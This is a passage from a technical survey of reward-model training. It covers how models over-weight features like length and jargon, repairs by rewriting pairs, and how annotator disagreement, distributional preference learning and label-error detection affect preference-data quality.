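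#### How far the training data explains it

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data to see whether reward models had learned these preferences from the labels. Annotators chose the structured response in 65.5% of pairs where only one was structured, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one had jargon. The researchers conclude that reward models can turn small imbalances into much stronger preferences.

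The skew rate can't show amplification, because it measures only how often the structured version scores higher, not by how much. A reward model that matched the 65.5% preference for structure without amplifying it would add log(0.655 / 0.345), or 0.64, to the reward of a structured response. With everything else equal, it would score the structured version higher in every pair, giving a skew rate of 100%. Comparing the reward margins with 0.64 would be a better test.

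On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. The paper describes them as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices. Both figures come from the rewritten pairs, not the training data. The difference in sign is more informative than the ratio, because it shows that the models favored these features while people leaned slightly against them.

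Length, vagueness and sycophancy had similar correlations with the labels in the training sample and with people's choices on the rewrites. People preferred the longer rewrite in only a third of pairs, so the Skywork labels probably didn't favour length either. The reward models may have learned to prefer length in earlier training, or from some other feature that accompanies it. The labels do seem to explain the models' preference for jargon. In the original data, jargon may often have appeared in expert answers to technical questions, whereas the rewrites added it where it wasn't needed.

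#### Repair with rewritten pairs

To reduce the reward models' reliance on a feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected one. They left the chosen response and the labels unchanged. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature, added ordinary examples in two cases, and fine-tuned the reward models on the resulting data.

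| Feature | Change in skew rate, in points | Change in disagreement with people, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the general benchmark RewardBench hardly changed. Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance. The repair lowers the reward for a feature whether or not the model over-weighted it, because the response with the feature is the rejected one in every new pair. The rewards for structure and sycophancy didn't need lowering, which probably explains why disagreement rose slightly for those two features. A single model trained on the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness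 together still preferred the longer version 45.2% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. These figures don't rule out that the models came to rely on some sixth feature instead.

### Rewriting during training

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use rewrites to decide how much each pair should count while the reward model is still learning. Before training, simple rules produce several variants of each chosen response with plainer formatting, wording or tone. During training, the current model scores them. Let m be the original margin and m₁ to m_K the margins after replacing the chosen response with each of its K variants. The sensitivity score is

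s = average of |m − m_k| + μ × (share of variants with m_k below 0)

and the pair's loss is multiplied by a weight of 1 − s, or by 0.1 if that is larger. The second term counts preference flips, and μ sets their importance.

Suppose a pair has a margin of 0.5 and its two variants have margins of 0.4 and −0.1. The changes are 0.1 and 0.6, which average 0.35. One of the two variants flips the preference, so with a μ of 0.5 the second term is 0.25. The score is 0.60, so the pair counts for 40% of its usual weight.

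The researchers trained Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, and tested them mainly on RM-Bench. Its Hard split pairs plainly written correct responses with more elaborately presented wrong ones.

| Reward model | RM-Bench overall | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 69.0% | 91.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 73.1% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 72.2% | 90.3% | 49.8% |
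| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 74.2% | 90.4% | 54.4% |

The smaller model's 41.3% is worse than guessing, so presentation was pushing it toward wrong choices. DynaCF raised it to the level of guessing, which is an improvement but leaves much of the problem in place. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model gained 2.6 points and the larger one gained 0.1.

The most useful result concerns when to calculate the scores. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller model with different schedules:

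| When the scores were calculated | Overall | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 69.0% | 41.3% |
| Once, before training | 66.4% | 38.5% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| Repeatedly, at the lowest frequency tested | 70.6% | 44.1% |
| Throughout training | 73.1% | 50.0% |

Weights fixed before training did more harm than good. At that stage the network hasn't learned to score responses, so its sensitivity to formatting is weak evidence of what it will later rely on. A pair's sensitivity depends on both the pair and the current model, so a list of suspect pairs from one checkpoint may be out of date by the next.

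The score depends on the size of the margins, so a confident preference can look fragile. If a plainer variant lowers a margin from 3 to 2, the predicted probability falls only from 95% to 88%, but the weight falls to its minimum of 0.1. The flip term also applies when the original margin was already negative, so DynaCF can reduce the weight of correctly labelled pairs that contradict a heuristic.

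Liu and colleagues rewrite only the chosen response, which they list as a limitation. If both responses use bold text, the formatting gives neither an advantage, but removing it from only the chosen one may shift the margin and make the pair look dependent on bold text. The method also involves no human comparisons, so it reduces the weight of pairs in which people reasonably cared about presentation.

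### What a rewrite can get wrong

A rewriting test assumes that only the intended feature has changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate length with two answers about exercise. The short one covers better cardiovascular health, stronger muscles and reduced stress. The long one adds jogging, cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day and a note about cortisol, in much more technical language. A preference for the long answer could be a preference for length, information or jargon. Their example of a vague answer also has a series of short headings, and the reward models favoured structure, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for headings.

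The rewriting instructions can also be faulty. The prompt that Bharadwaj and colleagues print for removing structure instructs GPT-4o to remove agreeable language instead. This may be only a copying error in the appendix. If they used this prompt in the experiment, the supposedly unstructured versions could have kept their lists, and the experiment on structure would need to be repeated.

One remedy is to check each rewrite for side effects. Ravuru and Srivastava had a reviewer read 100 accepted edits, and found that 98 removed the pattern and 94 kept the right answer. This result is reassuring for short sentences with a definite answer, but nobody has an equally clear criterion for whether two chatbot responses are equally good. Their edits also often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is only an upper limit on the effect of any one pattern. On a dataset of online comments,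 all ten patterns passed when removed together, but one failed when BERT was tested with only that pattern removed.

Revel and colleagues instead measured the side effects of rewriting. They had a small language model change the style of about 1% of HH, labelled the new versions for five features, and used regression to find which changes went with new mistakes by the reward model. The reward model's accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect, and it was small. When the chosen response became less positive, the odds of a new mistake rose by 13%, which would turn a 10% risk into about 11%.

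Double rewriting corrects for the rewriter's general habits but not for habits that appear only when it rewrites in one direction. GPT-4o may add facts whenever it lengthens a text and drop them whenever it shortens one, and anyone comparing the two versions would then mistake the effect of the facts for an effect of length. Rewriting by rule, as in DynaCF, avoids this problem but allows only simple changes.

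The human judgements used in the comparison can also be weak evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited online workers to annotate four of the features, but the three annotators for vagueness were authors of the paper, who knew what they were testing. They agreed with one another more than the workers did, and the large disagreement between models and people on vagueness depends on these three annotators' judgement.

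For length, the votes were badly split. After dropping ties and three-way splits, the researchers had 89 pairs and an agreement rate of 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. That implies only about 14 pairs (16%) had unanimous votes. Voters choosing at random would be unanimous on 14% to 25% of such pairs, depending on how often they called a tie. People leaned towards the shorter version overall, but the majority on any single pair was close to random.

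This limits how well any reward model could do. The majority preferred the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, so a model that always scored the shorter one higher would be marked as miscalibrated on those pairs, even if everyone had the same mild preference for brevity. With more votes on each pair, one could compare the model's predicted probability with the share of people who chose each version.

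## What the scores mean when people disagree about the label

Confidence, PVI and memorisation all depend on how well a model predicts the recorded label. If a question has one right answer, a low score means either the model or the label is wrong. Many preference pairs have no right answer, so a pair may score low even though neither is wrong.

### Four pairs with the same scores

A low or unstable score has at least four possible sources. In each of these invented examples, the annotator chose response B:

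- *Label error.* Someone with a nut allergy asks for a biscuit recipe. Response A uses oats and response B uses ground almonds. The annotator overlooked the almonds and would withdraw the choice on noticing them.
- *Nearly equal responses.* Someone asks for another word for "happy". Response A is "glad" and response B is "cheerful". The annotator had no preference and clicked on one.
- *A pair too hard for the model.* Someone asks for a proof. Response A divides by a quantity that could be zero, while response B is sound. The annotator, a mathematician, saw the difference, but the reward model can't.
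- *A contested pair.* Someone asks whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair. Response A advises telling her and response B advises staying out of it. Thoughtful people disagree.

Suppose a reward model gives the recorded label probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.40 at successive checkpoints for all four pairs. Each pair then has a confidence of 0.40, a variability of 0.04 and a final PVI of −0.32, because the formulas use only those probabilities. Memorisation scores don't distinguish the pairs either, since a network can memorise an accidental or random label as well as one that reflects a considered opinion.

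Real data also mixes wrong labels with ambiguous examples. Among WinoGrande's hard-to-learn examples, Swayamdipta and colleagues found a sentence in which Jason, unlike Joel, is deep in debt because ___ managed a fortune poorly. The recorded answer is Joel, which is plainly wrong. In another hard example, Aaron can keep hitting the snooze button and Samuel can't, and the question is who starts work at 10 am. The researchers considered both names plausible. Their check of flagged examples counted wrong labels and ambiguous examples together, so it doesn't show how many labels were errors. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that annotators agreed less on examples with lower PVI.

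Separating the four sources takes further information about the people or the model:

| Source | Same annotator, after reflection | Other competent people | A better model's probability for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label error | Switches to A | Choose A | Falls towards 0 |
| Nearly equal responses | Chooses either | Split | Stays near 0.5 |
| Too hard for the model | Chooses B again | Choose B | Rises towards 1 |
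| Contested pair | Chooses B again | Split | Approaches the share who prefer B |

Swayamdipta and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic uncertainty*, which comes from the example, from *model uncertainty*, which comes from the model's limitations. This distinction separates the proof from the affair but groups the affair with the two synonyms, even though nobody has a firm view about the synonyms.

### A pair on which people split 60 to 40

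Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. A calibrated reward model gives A a probability of 0.6, and no model that sees only the text can do better on average. The PVI of the recorded label then depends on who happened to annotate the pair:

| Recorded choice | Model's probability | PVI |
|---|---|---|
| A, with the majority | 0.6 | 1 + log₂ 0.6 = 0.26 |
| B, with the minority | 0.4 | 1 + log₂ 0.4 = −0.32 |

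The average PVI is 0.6 × 0.26 − 0.4 × 0.32, or 0.03 bits. In 1,000 such pairs with one annotator each, about 400 labels would have a negative PVI. These would be exactly the labels from annotators in the minority, and none of them has to be a mistake.

The smaller the minority, the more its labels look like errors. If 95% of people prefer A, a recorded choice of B has a PVI of −3.32. The model's prediction would be equally well calibrated if everyone preferred A and annotators clicked on the wrong response 5% of the time, so we can't use even a perfectly calibrated model's scores to distinguish a rare opinion from a misclick.

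Memorisation completely hides disagreement about a pair's label. If a network has trained on the pair for several epochs and gives its recorded label a probability of 0.95, the pair's PVI is 0.93 whether that label is A or B. A data map would place the pair among the easy ones in both cases. The disagreement can show up only in held-out predictions, and only if the network has learned it from similar pairs.

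### Adding who is judging

Suppose the 60% belong to one group that always chooses A, and the 40% to another that always chooses B. A model given the text and the annotator's group can predict every label. The usable information rises from 0.03 bits to 1 bit, and minority labels no longer look like errors.

The rise depends on how firmly each group holds its view. In all three of these populations, group 1 contains 60% of the people and A wins 60% of the time:

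| How people choose | Usable information in the text | In the text and group |
|---|---|---|
| Members of both groups pick A 60% of the time | 0.03 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Group 1 picks A 80% of the time, group 2 30% | 0.03 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Group 1 always picks A, group 2 never does | 0.03 bits | 1 bit |

The gain is the conditional V-information of the group, given the text, and it can serve as a test for hidden disagreement:

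1. Train a model on the prompt and both responses.
2. Train another model on the same text plus the annotator's group.
3. Subtract the second model's average loss from the first's, in bits, on pairs and annotators that neither model has seen.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times with the groups shuffled at random among the annotators. The real gain should exceed the gains from shuffled groups.

The test needs a record of each annotator's group and enough labels from every group on similar pairs. It doesn't need several labels for the same pair, because the model can learn a group's preferences from one set of pairs and apply them to another.

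A clear gain shows that the groups choose differently, but the reason may be trivial, such as different instructions. A gain of zero is weak evidence that people agree. The researchers may have recorded people's ages when the real division was between experts and beginners, or the model may have failed to combine the group with the text.

Knowing each annotator's group can also reveal a heuristic that the tests in *Data Checklist* would miss. Suppose half the annotators always choose the longer response and the other half always choose the shorter one. Length alone provides 0 bits of information about the label and counts as inapplicable, but length and annotator group together provide 1 bit.

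### When the labels are anonymous

Many datasets don't record anything about the annotator. In that case, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove, forced choices between two responses can't show why people disagree. In their model, a person may prefer A, prefer B or have no strict preference. Someone with no preference who has to choose flips a fair coin. The table gives three populations in which A wins 60% of the time:

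| How people choose | Two people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | "No preference", if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A, 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A, 80% have no preference | 48% | 40% | 80% |

All three populations produce the same anonymous labels. No matter how many of those labels we collect, any test for telling two of the populations apart will have at least a 50% chance of error on one of them. The difference between the first two percentages in each row measures *persistent disagreement*, which is disagreement that comes from stable differences between people. The last column identifies hidden ties. A dataset therefore needs both repeated labels from the same annotators and an option to abstain.

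Measuring this for a single pair requires labels from many people. In one simulation with entirely synthetic data, Saravanan and colleagues gave each pair 512 ordinary labels, up to 64 repeats and up to 64 labels with the option to abstain. The method reliably separated the three explanations only with both kinds of extra label. At the simulation's settings, their mathematical guarantee requires about 9,000 repeats and 36,000 ordinary labels to classify one pair with 95% certainty.

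Averaging over a dataset is more practical. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 pairs, and one of them then labels all the pairs again. If the two people disagree on 40% of pairs and the repeated labels differ on 20%, the gap is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2. This would show that much of the disagreement is persistent, but not which pairs it affects. The second round should come much later, because someone who remembers their first answers may repeat them, which would exaggerate the gap.

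Saravanan and colleagues point out that persistent disagreement may reflect stable differences in how annotators interpret the task, as well as differences in values. For example, a worker who had misread the instructions for Anthropic's harmlessness data would probably repeat the mistake when asked again.

Repeated labels may be unnecessary if the dataset shows which labels came from the same person. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) train a network on pairs of comparisons, with both labels in a pair from one person, to predict the probability of each combination of choices. They then enter the same comparison twice to estimate how often one person would pick A both times. If 60% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B, this probability is 0.6. If everyone picked A at random 60% of the time, it would be 0.36. The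 difference of 0.24 is the variance between people in the probability of choosing A. This estimate is possible for PRISM and Community Alignment because both link labels to users, but it relies on the network's predictions being sensible for repeated comparisons, which it may never have seen in training.

Stronger assumptions about how people choose can replace some of the missing information. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), the time people take to choose can be enough to recover the population's average preference from anonymous labels. The method assumes that people accumulate evidence until they reach a threshold that is the same for everyone, so it could mistake a cautious person for an undecided one. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovers the preferences of two simulated annotators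 without knowing who gave which label, but only when the correct model of both annotators is built into the training.

### Distributional preference learning

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define *hidden context* as anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It includes the annotator's identity, the instructions and random error. A reward model has to combine these influences into one number for each response, and the researchers prove which rule it follows.

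#### Borda count

The Borda count of a response is the average probability that a person prefers it to another available response. With unlimited data and every pair equally likely to appear, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average value to people, because a Borda count doesn't directly measure how much each person cares.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value from an answer that mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but only 20% of them prefer the answer with the grant. A reward model that fits their choices gives that answer a margin of log(0.2 / 0.8),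 or −1.39, over the answer without it, so the policy learns to leave the grant out.

The researchers also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. If the low-income students gained only 1 point, people would make the same choices, but leaving out the grant would then be right by that standard.

PVI can also be misleading when the reward model gives each response a single number. Suppose three equal groups rank responses A, B and C in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. The three Borda counts are equal, so the reward model gives all three responses the same reward and every label has a PVI of 0. A model that takes both responses as input together could predict two thirds of the labels correctly and extract an average of 0.08 bits per label.

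Borda counts also depend on which other responses people compared. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from answers to 1,519 questions in Pew surveys of American opinion, then varied how often each answer appeared in comparisons. This could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. The effect may be smaller in ordinary reward-model training. When Shirali and colleagues simulated users with three different preferences about length on Anthropic's HH data, a reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases. Training on labels that all three kinds of user agreed on raised this to 93.9%.

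#### Predicting a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning* (DPL) to detect hidden context. The reward model predicts a distribution of rewards for each response. In one version, this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability that response a beats response b is

P(a beats b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) ),

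where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A second version, called categorical, predicts a probability for each of several fixed reward levels.

If response a's mean score is 1 higher than response b's, a wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. One pair can't determine both the difference and the spread, because a 60 to 40 split fits a difference of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 as well as a difference of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. The model has to learn the spread from how consistently each response wins or loses against others.

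For a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues measure the share of variation in reward that the text explains:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of s²)

A low r² is a sign of hidden context.

The first test of distributional preference learning (DPL) used artificial responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's value equals its number. From 0.8 upwards, the value is either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin toss. The response at 0.9 is worth 0.9 on average but has the same Borda count as the response at 0.4, which is worth less than half as much. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda counts, while DPL correctly predicted a wide spread of values above 0.8.

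They then trained a reward model on Anthropic's HH data. When the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of that data are combined, the model's input doesn't include which standard the annotator used.

| Training data | r², normal version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest on the combined data, so the method detected the conflict without any information about it. However, an r² value means little without a comparison, since 0.53 was the result for the combined data in the normal version and for harmlessness alone in the categorical version. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset usually can't make such a comparison because they have no version of the data without the hidden context.

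A low r² also doesn't show that people disagree. DPL trains on anonymous choices, so it can't distinguish random inconsistency from firm opposing views, which can produce identical labels. This is consistent with the researchers' claim, because their definition of hidden context includes random error. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, without information about annotators, no estimator that minimises an average loss can consistently recover the variance of people's reward differences.

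The predicted spread was still useful for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. For categorical DPL, the figure was 32.1% when comparing average rewards but 13.4% when comparing the 1st percentile of each distribution. A helpful but harmful response gets a wide distribution, so its low end is below that of a refusal. Categorical DPL's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

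*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) later compared such predictions directly with human ratings. It reports that the predicted reward distributions more often had several peaks when repeated ratings showed more disagreement.

### Can a feature be spurious without a gold standard?

Lamparth and colleagues define a spurious feature in terms of the true reward, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect an artefact where there is "no inherent reason" for a feature to predict the label. Both descriptions assume a standard of quality. Maths problems have one, because a wrong solution is wrong at any length. For many other prompts, people's preferences are the only standard, and people may have preferences about the feature itself.

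Shirali and colleagues give an example in which one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the same average value, so a researcher might conclude that length doesn't matter when choosing between them, even though two of the three groups care strongly about it. Calling length spurious would mean deciding that those groups are wrong to care, and nothing in the preference data supports that.

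Over-reliance can be measured against how often people choose each response, without a correct label. Suppose 60% of people prefer the longer of two versions that differ only in length. A reward model that matches this rate gives the longer version a margin of log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. A model with a margin of 2.2 predicts that 90% would prefer the longer version, so it over-weights length, whether or not the longer version is better. A model with a margin of zero under-weights length.

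Classification research takes a similar approach. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) scores models against the full distribution of annotators' labels, and cites an earlier argument that the usual calibration measure is ill-defined when there is no single correct label. The comparison has to use the share of people who chose each label, because a measure of uncertainty doesn't show which label they preferred. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 have the same variance but describe opposite opinions.

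A few votes give only a rough estimate of how divided people are. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying labels, notes that even a model that knew the whole population's split could not exactly match a sample of five labels. If the population were split 60 to 40, the share among five random voters would be off by 17 percentage points on average, and the minority view would win the vote 32% of the time.

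The reply works for over-weighting, which is a comparison between the model and people. It doesn't justify the word "spurious", and it leaves open whose opinions count. A reward model can also match people's opinions and still produce a bad outcome, as with the one that penalises information about the Pell Grant, which matches its users' choices exactly.

Even a perfectly calibrated reward can remove the minority's preference from the policy's output. If the starting model gave both responses equal probability, a penalty weight of 0.04 would turn the margin of 0.41 into odds of about 25,000 to 1 under the optimal policy. The 40% who prefer the other response would almost never see it.

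## Evidence from preference data with recorded disagreement

A few datasets keep several people's judgements of the same item, so researchers can compare a model's scores with what people actually thought.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained individual annotators' labels for two preference datasets whose developers had published only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each labeled by four annotators, who could call a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1-point difference between an annotator's scores for the two responses as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

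A pair is called diverging if annotators preferred opposite responses and at least one of them felt strongly. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs are diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so a developer who downloads it would not see how common they were.

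### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, listed ten reasons for disagreement, and had three of the researchers classify another 50 pairs from each. A pair can have several reasons. The main ones were:

| Reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
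| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of the remaining reasons concern refusals. In MultiPref, 20% of the disagreements involved a choice between two refusals.

Length is the best-known heuristic and also the most common subject of disagreement. When two models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one wrote 356 words and the other wrote 53, and annotators disagreed about which response they preferred. So even when people prefer longer responses on average, many of them may want shorter ones.

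The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, not annotator error, but their evidence for ruling out error as the main cause is weak. The last row of the table covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or forgiven, but the table has no category for careless clicks. The researchers also inferred the reasons for disagreement from the texts, without asking the annotators. Whenever two responses differed in length, they could attribute the disagreement to length, even if an annotator had picked the wrong response by accident.

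### Reward models on diverging pairs

If a reward model's scores reflected disagreement between annotators, the margin between two responses would be small when annotators disagreed about which was better. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models, some on the majority label and others on every annotator's label. On MultiPref, they also tested two large published reward models.

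One model learned to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores directly. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most called a tie. On diverging pairs the gap was 1.22, rising to 1.34 where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. The researchers describe the models' behaviour on diverging and agreed pairs as similar, which slightly overstates the result for this model, since 1.22 is halfway between the figures for agreed pairs and ties. But the gap was larger where the disagreement was stronger, when ideally it would be smaller.

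A possible explanation is that people disagree most strongly about responses that differ greatly, for example in length. A reward model that relies on length would give those pairs a large margin.

To measure detection, the researchers ranked pairs from smallest margin to largest and calculated the AUC for identifying strongly diverging pairs. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Training on every annotator's label did not improve detection. On MultiPref, it lowered the average probability for the favoured response from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties, so the models became less confident on both, but the AUC also fell, from 0.458 to 0.438.

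The comparison group probably included ties, which have the smallest margins and would help explain the values below 0.5. Even so, a margin near zero was useless as a sign of disagreement in these experiments. This is a problem for any score that treats a near-even prediction as evidence that a pair is contested.

Language models used as judges had the same weakness. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs, 73.1% of agreed ones and 42.6% of ties. A dataset labeled by such a judge would therefore record a winner for many pairs on which people disagree.

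#### Using ties and strength of preference

Zhang and colleagues got better results from reward models that predict a distribution. Their version treats the difference between two rewards as a normal variable and divides its range into labels. A difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Two pairs with an average difference of zero can then produce very different labels:

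| Standard deviation of the difference | Ties | Slight preferences | Significant preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

People in the first row barely care which response wins, while many of those in the second row care a lot and disagree. Forced choices would split 50 to 50 in both rows, but the extra labels let the model learn the difference.

This model reached an AUC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with about the same accuracy as an ordinary reward model. A second model, which predicts the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 scores, reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. The normal version of distributional preference learning, which uses neither ties nor strength, reached 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2. Its accuracy on MultiPref was only 53%, so it may have trained badly.

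An AUC of 0.648 is weak, but even a perfect detector would score below 1, because a few labels per pair give only a rough measure of how divided people are. Suppose people would split 60 to 40 on half the pairs and 90 to 10 on the rest, and four people judge each pair. All four would agree on 16% of the 60 to 40 pairs, and at least one would disagree with the others on 34% of the 90 to 10 pairs. Even a detector given the true split of every pair would therefore have an AUC of only 0.76.

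### Separating errors from legitimate variation

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate label errors from minority opinions by asking annotators to reconsider their own labels. The labels were for 500 natural language inference items from MultiNLI on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

In the first round, four annotators gave each item one or more labels, with a sentence explaining each. At least a month later, the same four people read all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if everyone who gave it rejected their own explanation. Of the 878 labels across the 500 items, 129 (14.7%) were errors. With these removed, the items still had an average of 1.5 labels each.

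One item pairs a sentence stating that a newspaper price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" with a second sentence stating that preprints can cost as much as $5. An annotator marked this as a contradiction because the text gives the price as 5 or 6 cents, but later rejected that reasoning. Two of the other three annotators accepted the reasoning, so a vote would have kept the label even though the annotator who gave it had withdrawn it.

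Weber-Genzel and colleagues then used several detectors to rank all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision measures how near the top of the ranking the errors are, and a random ranking would score 14.7%. The last column gives the result of ranking labels by how many of the four annotators chose them and using the detector only to break ties.

| Detector | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 | As a tie-breaker |
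|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence on a data map | 22.8% | 24 | 50.4% |
| High variability on a data map | 22.3% | 23 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4's rating of the explanations | 31.3% | 46 | 47.4% |
| Few votes among 100 crowdworkers | 32.5% | 35 | 49.8% |
| Few of the four annotators chose the label | 40.8% | 42 | – |
| Few approvals from the other annotators | 46.5% | 47 | 47.8% |

Data maps found label errors better than chance, but three quarters of the labels they ranked as most suspicious were not errors. About half of the top 100 were valid labels on items with more than one valid answer. A random list of 100 would have contained roughly as many, so the maps hardly distinguished these labels from others.

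Data maps were much more useful when combined with labels from several people. Many labels had been chosen by just one annotator each, and the data map helped identify which of those were mistakes. The ranking that combined both sources was the best.

The comparison favours the human methods in some respects. A label counts as an error only if every supporter changes their mind, so a label with several supporters is automatically less likely to count as one. GPT-4's input also included the explanations, while the data maps' input did not. The maps came from a small model, DistilRoBERTa, trained on these 500 items, far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands in the original data-map experiments.

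*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reuses the two rounds of labels to estimate each item's difficulty separately from stable differences between annotators. The same separation would be useful for preference pairs.

These results come from inference data, so the 14.7% error rate does not measure how many preference labels are wrong. The procedure should work on preference data if people see the pair and everyone's reasons again and say which response they would choose now, instead of approving explanations. Approval would expose few mistakes, because an explanation such as "I like the shorter one" makes sense whatever the responses say. Data maps would probably score low on preference data too, because a pair often has two defensible answers and the maps don't use people's reasons for choosing either one.

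### Random flips and organised disagreement

The original data-map experiments perfectly separated flipped WinoGrande labels from clean ones, but only about a quarter of the top-ranked labels in VariErr were errors. Artificial errors are easier to find because they are unrelated to what makes an item difficult, and they are also easier for a reward model to ignore.

Shen and colleagues found that accuracy held up until they had flipped 30% to 40% of the labels in a preference dataset. The arithmetic of random flips explains much of this. If people choose response A with probability p, flipping 30% of the labels at random changes the share for A to

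0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.

A share of 0.9 becomes 0.66 and a share of 0.6 becomes 0.54. The majority's choice stays ahead in every pair, so with enough data the model still ranks the responses correctly, though with smaller margins.

People who disagree don't do so at random. Suppose 30% of all labels differ from the usual preference as before, but they all concern half of the topics, on which a group of annotators has a firm opposing view. In that half, 60% of labels are reversed:

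| | Share for A, random flips | Share for A, flips on half the topics |
|---|---|---|
| Topics with opposing views | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Other topics | 0.66 | 0.90 |

The reward model now reverses its ranking on half of the topics, even though the same number of labels differ. Robustness to random label flips is therefore no evidence that a reward model will be robust to a group of annotators who have different tastes or share a misunderstanding of the instructions.

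Randomly flipping labels also makes calibration look better. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels cut the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.183 to 0.086. Shen and colleagues tested each pair in both orders, so a model that predicted 50% for every pair would have had no gap.

They found that predictions moved towards 50% faster for Anthropic's HH than for UltraFeedback, and suggest that HH had noisier labels to begin with. Disagreement between annotators could also explain the difference, as could similarity between responses, since they also found that the two responses in a pair tend to be more alike in HH than in UltraFeedback.

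### Which principles annotators favour

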